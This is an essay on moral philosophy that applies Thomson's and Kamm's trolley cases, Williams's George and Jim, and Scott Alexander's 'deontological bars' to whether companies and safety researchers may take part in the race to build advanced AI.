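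If Thomson is right, a newcomer to AI may not enter the race even if doing so would redirect its rival's threat, because by staying out it would only be letting the rival's victims die. A low probability of disaster might not make entry permissible either. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, quotes her view that the bystander may not even toss a coin between himself and the workman. She thought it unfair to impose a 50% risk of death on someone to do something one is free not to do. The same complaint seems to apply to a company that imposes a 5% risk when it is free to stay out of the race.

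Her objection that the bystander imposes a sacrifice on others that he wouldn't make himself applies less well to the lab, since its staff would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else. But this answers only half of her argument. A taxi driver who jumps a drawbridge shares the risk with his passengers, but that doesn't mean they consented to it.

### The replies to Thomson

Kamm doubts that we can infer much about a two-option case from a verdict about a three-option case. We may kill a murderer if that is the only way to stop him, but not if we could stop him by shooting him in the leg. Thomson could answer that we would actually shoot him in the leg, whereas her bystander would decline to sacrifice himself, and permissibly so. Kamm replies that an option can matter even if nobody takes it. If the bystander has to choose between himself and another person, he might be obliged to treat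 the two equally, an obligation he would not have without that choice. She does not think he has this obligation, though, and would let him turn the trolley on the workman even in the three-option case.

She also denies that people may impose on others only the losses they would accept themselves. Suppose a bystander could save five swimmers by throwing them his spare life preserver but is too mean to do it. He may still throw them somebody else's spare, even if the owner objects. Both ought to have helped, so the bystander's refusal to give up his own spare does not make it wrong for him to take the owner's. Shaver makes a similar point about a president who once dodged the draft. Perhaps he cannot decently think himself entitled to conscript others, but whether he may depends on the reasons for having an army.

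Those examples involve burdens that people ought to bear or an agent who has done wrong, whereas nobody has a duty to die for five strangers. Kamm therefore adds cases in which nobody has to volunteer to bear the burden. A witness may give evidence that convicts a defendant, though neither would have to testify against himself. Someone may put up a shield that deflects a trolley from five people onto a sixth, even if he would not put it up when the trolley would bounce towards him. In her view, the bystander can't demand that the workman sacrifice himself, but he doesn't demand this by turning the trolley, and the workman may resist.

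The shield example will persuade only people who already accept that one may deflect a trolley towards somebody. The life preserver example is a stronger objection to Thomson's principle, because it shows that the principle must be restricted to sacrifices that nobody has a duty to make. Shaver considers this restricted version and says that most of us are more confident that one may turn the trolley than that the principle is true. He also points out that a bystander who is unwilling to die for the five could hand the switch to somebody who would have done so. It would be odd if the workman's fate depended on finding such a person.

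Surveys show that Thomson's example changes people's minds. Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser put the three choices to members of the public, and only about 18 percent said that the person at the switch should do nothing. In *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*, Di Nucci objected that Thomson's argument is about how people judge the ordinary case after considering the one with three choices. He tested this on 152 people. Of those who answered the ordinary question first, 67 percent said they should throw the switch, compared with 39 percent of those who had first considered sacrificing themselves. A third group first considered a case with a different stranger on each side track, and 56 percent of them then said they should throw the switch in the ordinary case.

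Di Nucci concludes that the thought of self-sacrifice causes the difference. But the third group had only 32 members, and chance could plausibly explain the gap between 39 and 56 percent (a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.09). Even a reliable effect would not show which answer is better, just as it was not settled by Norcross's students changing their minds when he changed the order of his cases.

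Several philosophers think Thomson's original view was right. In *Shunted trolleys and other diversions*, FitzPatrick (2023) argues that the bystander may turn the trolley and that Foot's theory needs only minor revisions to allow it. In *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, Peter Graham also rejects Thomson's later view, though he finds it illuminating. The case against a newcomer is therefore weak if it relies on Thomson's reversal alone. But for someone who accepts the reversal, it matters whether any AI company counts as a driver.

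### Which role the labs have

When OpenAI began in 2015, it had a fair claim to be a bystander. Google already owned DeepMind, and OpenAI had built nothing. It soon lost that claim. In January 2020 its researchers reported that language models improve predictably with more size, training data and computing power, which gave anyone with enough money a reason to build larger ones. OpenAI's GPT-3, released later that year, was more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and within three months Google had announced a competing chatbot.

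Anthropic's founders did much of the early work. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei all contributed to the scaling research and GPT-3 before co-founding Anthropic in 2021. Brown and Amodei had also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. They and their co-authors, some at DeepMind, published it in 2017 as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT, so research intended to make AI safer also helped make it a popular product.

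Some of the history supports seeing Anthropic as a bystander. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design GPT-3 uses, in 2017, and somebody would probably have scaled it up before long. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, but didn't release it to the public until March 2023, after ChatGPT. That release came too late to have started the race that ChatGPT set off, although the company has since competed in it at the frontier.

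Anthropic's founders played a part in the danger even if somebody else would have done the research, just as a careful lab is still responsible for a catastrophe it causes even if its rival would have caused one. Yet contributing to a danger is not enough to make someone a driver. Foot's driver controls the vehicle that is about to kill people, whereas Anthropic's founders gave up whatever control they had over OpenAI's models when they left, and OpenAI's present leaders now decide what to do with those models. The founders are more like someone who taught a reckless man to drive, who bears some responsibility for what follows but isn't steering the car.

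In one of Kamm's cases, a driver is thrown from his trolley and lands beside a switch. If he leaves the switch alone, he lets five people die at that moment, but he will also have killed them, because he started the trolley. Kamm thinks he may turn it towards one person instead. She suggests that Foot's view could allow this if it permitted killing to avoid becoming the killer of a larger number. A founder who helped start the AI race and then left the company might claim the same permission.

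A lab does control its own current models, as Foot's driver controls his trolley. But the driver has to choose whom to kill only because his brakes have failed, whereas a lab can stop training a model or keep it off the market. As long as the lab can do that, its control gives it a reason to stop, but no reason to direct the harm at anyone.

### Why the driver's role may not help

A lab that helped cause the rival's danger and can no longer stop it directly might argue that it has a special responsibility to prevent the deaths, and therefore more freedom than a bystander in how it does so. Thomson considered a similar argument in 1985. In her example, the surgeon in Transplant is to blame for his five patients' illness because, overworked and careless, he gave them a chemical that destroyed their organs. If they die, he will have killed them. In a worse version, he poisoned them deliberately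 to inherit their money and now repents. She thought it plain that he may not take the healthy young man's organs in either version.

This is puzzling if killing five is worse than killing one, since the surgeon could reduce his victims from five to one by operating. Thomson answers that the five killings are partly in his past, and he can now choose only whether to kill the young man or let the five die. She compares him with someone told by a villain to kill one person, or the villain will kill five. Just as nobody may infringe the one person's rights to improve the villain's moral record, the surgeon may not infringe the young man's rights to improve his own.

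On Thomson's 2008 account, the driver is still choosing at this moment between killing five and killing one. Kamm argues that even he may not use just any means. He may turn the trolley, but he may not topple a man from a bridge into its path or set off a bomb that would stop it but kill a bystander. Thomson's principle that he must not kill five if he can kill one instead would permit all three, so it is too broad.

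One could defend the driver's special freedom by limiting it to steering, since his job is to drive well. Kamm replies that if he could stop the trolley by toppling a rock or setting off a harmless bomb, he would have to do so, although neither is part of his job. His obligations depend on what he is permitted to do. Similarly, if a stranger needs to get to hospital, I may take your car without asking, whether or not I promised to drive him there. His need justifies taking the car, and my promise only gives me an additional reason.

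She is cautious about generalising this. A driver at a fork who must kill one of two people may perhaps toss a coin, but a bystander may not toss a coin to decide whether to move a trolley from one person to another. She therefore claims only that, in cases like the lab's, the fact that an agent would otherwise kill a greater number gives him no special permission to kill a smaller number.

The lab's responsibility can still turn what is optional for a bystander into a duty, and it may require greater sacrifices. Kamm thinks someone who would otherwise kill innocent people might be permitted to give up his wealth to save them, even if this seriously deprived his family, while a bystander might not be. Thomson thought the driver must turn the trolley on himself if he can. A lab that accepts responsibility for the race would have to consider comparable sacrifices, such as spending its profits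 on defences against its competitors' models, backing laws that would hurt its own business, or closing if that would lower the danger. Its past gives it a stronger reason to do all of these, but on Kamm's view it does not permit the lab to launch a dangerous system of its own.

### George, Jim and the person who would do worse

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), his debate with J. J. C. Smart, Bernard Williams set Jim's story beside that of George, a chemist. George has just finished his doctorate, has poor health and small children, and cannot find work. An older colleague offers him a job at a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will otherwise go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would pursue the research more zealously. The colleague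 is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him.

Utilitarians would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot the captive. Williams thought this was wrong for George and probably right for Jim, but his main objection was that in both cases utilitarians ignore the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what he does himself, rather than for what other people do. They are committed instead to what he called negative responsibility, the view that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If Jim refuses and the soldier Pedro shoots all twenty captives, a utilitarian treats those deaths as a result of Jim's choice like any other. Williams answered that Jim would not have *made* Pedro shoot, and that the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative".

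Williams connected this special responsibility with integrity, which he thought utilitarians could not make sense of. People's deepest commitments are what their lives are about. If George must drop his opposition to these weapons whenever someone else's plans make that the most useful thing to do, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams replied that critics who call George squeamish assume what they need to prove, because they treat his feelings as unpleasant sensations when those feelings express his belief that the work is wrong.

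The colleague's argument is the careful lab's argument on a smaller scale. Premise 3 is more secure in George's case, because the laboratory has only one vacancy and George would certainly keep the other chemist out by taking it. Williams still thought he should refuse. But George could help the world mainly by doing his job badly, or at least slowly. The lab hopes to displace its rival by being good at the work they both do, so in that respect it resembles the keener chemist.

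How far George's case counts against a lab depends on the convictions of the people who run it. Williams's objection is about George's integrity and gives the people the weapons might kill no grounds for complaint. A founder who thinks it is fine to build advanced AI carefully does not betray their convictions by doing so. The objection applies to someone who believes that nobody should be building it now but builds it because others will.

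Jim's case has features that the lab's lacks. The captives are standing in front of him, begging him to accept, and they will certainly die if he refuses. Williams thought it might matter that the people at risk are actual and present, rather than hypothetical, future or elsewhere. He also warned that examples like these leave out how the agent came to be there. Jim came to the square by accident while looking for plants. If he had sold the captain the rifles, the captives might still beg him to shoot, but they could also blame him for helping to put them in danger.

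Williams considered and set aside the possibility that George might set a bad example. George is not a public figure, and other chemists have probably already made up their minds. This is much less true of a frontier lab. When a company that warns of extinction keeps building AI, it suggests to others that a responsible person may do the same.

### Whether supporting the least irresponsible lab crosses a line

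The blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Deontological Bars?*, asked whether there is a rule against supporting the AI company that seems least likely to cause a disaster. He was writing for people who try to produce good results within a few fixed rules, or "deontological bars". One such rule forbids assassinating a bad leader even when it looks beneficial, because far more people think they can foresee the benefits than really can. On this account, rules protect the public from bad judgment, whereas Kamm bases constraints on what the victim may demand.

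He illustrated the worry about AI companies with a Twitter poll. It asked whether people would become concentration camp guards if they expected to get away with being only 90 percent as brutal as their average colleague. The prisoners would be better off, but many people feel that it would still be wrong to take the job.

Alexander tried several tests for where the line falls. "Act as if everyone will follow your rule" forbids assassination, but it also seems to require Ukraine to abolish its army, since universal disarmament would end war. "Do not be the first to break a norm that generally functions" lets Ukraine keep its army, but it would also let him mislead his readers for a good cause, since so many people already spread falsehoods online. His best attempt forbids what would be bad if everyone did it, unless others are breaking the norm in a way that makes anyone who keeps it lose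 to them. Under this rule Ukraine may keep its army, because it would lose to an armed enemy without one, but Alexander may not mislead his readers, because other bloggers' falsehoods do not defeat him in this way.

He concluded that the norm against supporting AI companies no longer functions, since the companies have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. The careful lab's supporters would also not be betraying another group that is holding back, because there is no such group. He therefore thought that they cross no line, but he was uneasy because the same reasoning would let someone become a guard on the grounds that a replacement would be more brutal.

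His final test may not have this consequence. A guard who refuses the job does not lose to the brutal guard who takes it, or at least loses no more than an honest blogger loses to a dishonest one. The prisoners lose, and their claim not to be beaten still holds when other guards beat them. But if the test rejects the guard's defense, it also casts doubt on the defense of the lab's supporters, because an engineer or donor who stays away is not competing with anyone, whereas a company can say that it will fall behind unless it builds.

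The test also favours latecomers. The norm was much stronger when only a few organisations were trying to build such systems, and the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic helped to weaken it. Alexander worried about people who seize on any sign that a norm has collapsed. He was writing about assassins, but the same suspicion applies to a company that helped start the race and then cites it as an excuse.

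One reply to his essay argued that such a line must depend on what the person believes. Nobody thinks it wrong to work for a company that uses AI to help puppies. People object to supporting a frontier company because they believe it may kill everyone, and the reply argued that a supporter who doesn't believe this is not knowingly taking part in something that dangerous. On this view, a critic who thinks the supporter is wrong about the danger should say so instead of accusing him of breaking a rule, because the supposed rule would then be only a prediction about consequences.

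This is a fair warning against accusing people on the basis of beliefs they do not hold, but it goes too far. A drunk driver who thinks he drives well still does something wrong, and someone who avoids finding out what his employer is doing isn't excused by his ignorance. The reply offers the least protection to the leaders of the careful labs. Chief executives who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more hold the beliefs that, on this account, would make the work impermissible.

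### People who work only on safety

A person who joins a lab is not in the same position as the lab. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he does not think this settles whether he should work there. He knows people who work on safety at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful, and he believes they are right to do so.

The distinction between redirecting and creating a threat applies differently to a company and to one of its safety researchers. From the company's point of view, its next model is a new danger that will exist only if the company builds it. From the researcher's point of view, the company will build it with or without her, so the danger already exists and she can make it smaller. She resembles a mechanic who climbs aboard a moving trolley to repair its brakes. Her defence relies on the premise that somebody else will go ahead anyway,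 which is much easier to believe about a company that loses one employee than about a whole industry that loses one company.

Her case also differs from that of the guard, who beats prisoners, though less than others would. She adds no danger if her work does only what she intends. An engineer at the same company who makes its models more capable is more like the guard, even if he believes that his employer is the least bad of the developers.

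Carlsmith lists several ways safety staff may still do harm. Their presence can persuade the public to trust a company more than it deserves, and their salaries and shares may bias their views. Anthropic already employs so much of the field's talent that others might make better use of the next recruit. Carlsmith agreed with the company that he could write freely about AI, apart from his work there, as long as he spoke only for himself. He said he would have a strong reason to quit if he couldn't write as he wished, and he tries to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave.

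He disagrees that safety advocates should work only on restraining the companies from outside. He argues that employees can help a company share evidence of danger or support regulation, and that even a long pause would be of limited use unless people spent it learning how to make AI safe.

The hardest case for a safety researcher is when the company could not proceed without her work. Training with human feedback made language models better behaved, but it also made millions of people want to use them. If a company would not release a model without her tests or training methods, she can no longer say that the danger would have existed without her. So she would need to know whether the company would otherwise hold the model back or release it with worse safeguards, and she might have to ask before she starts, while she can still refuse.
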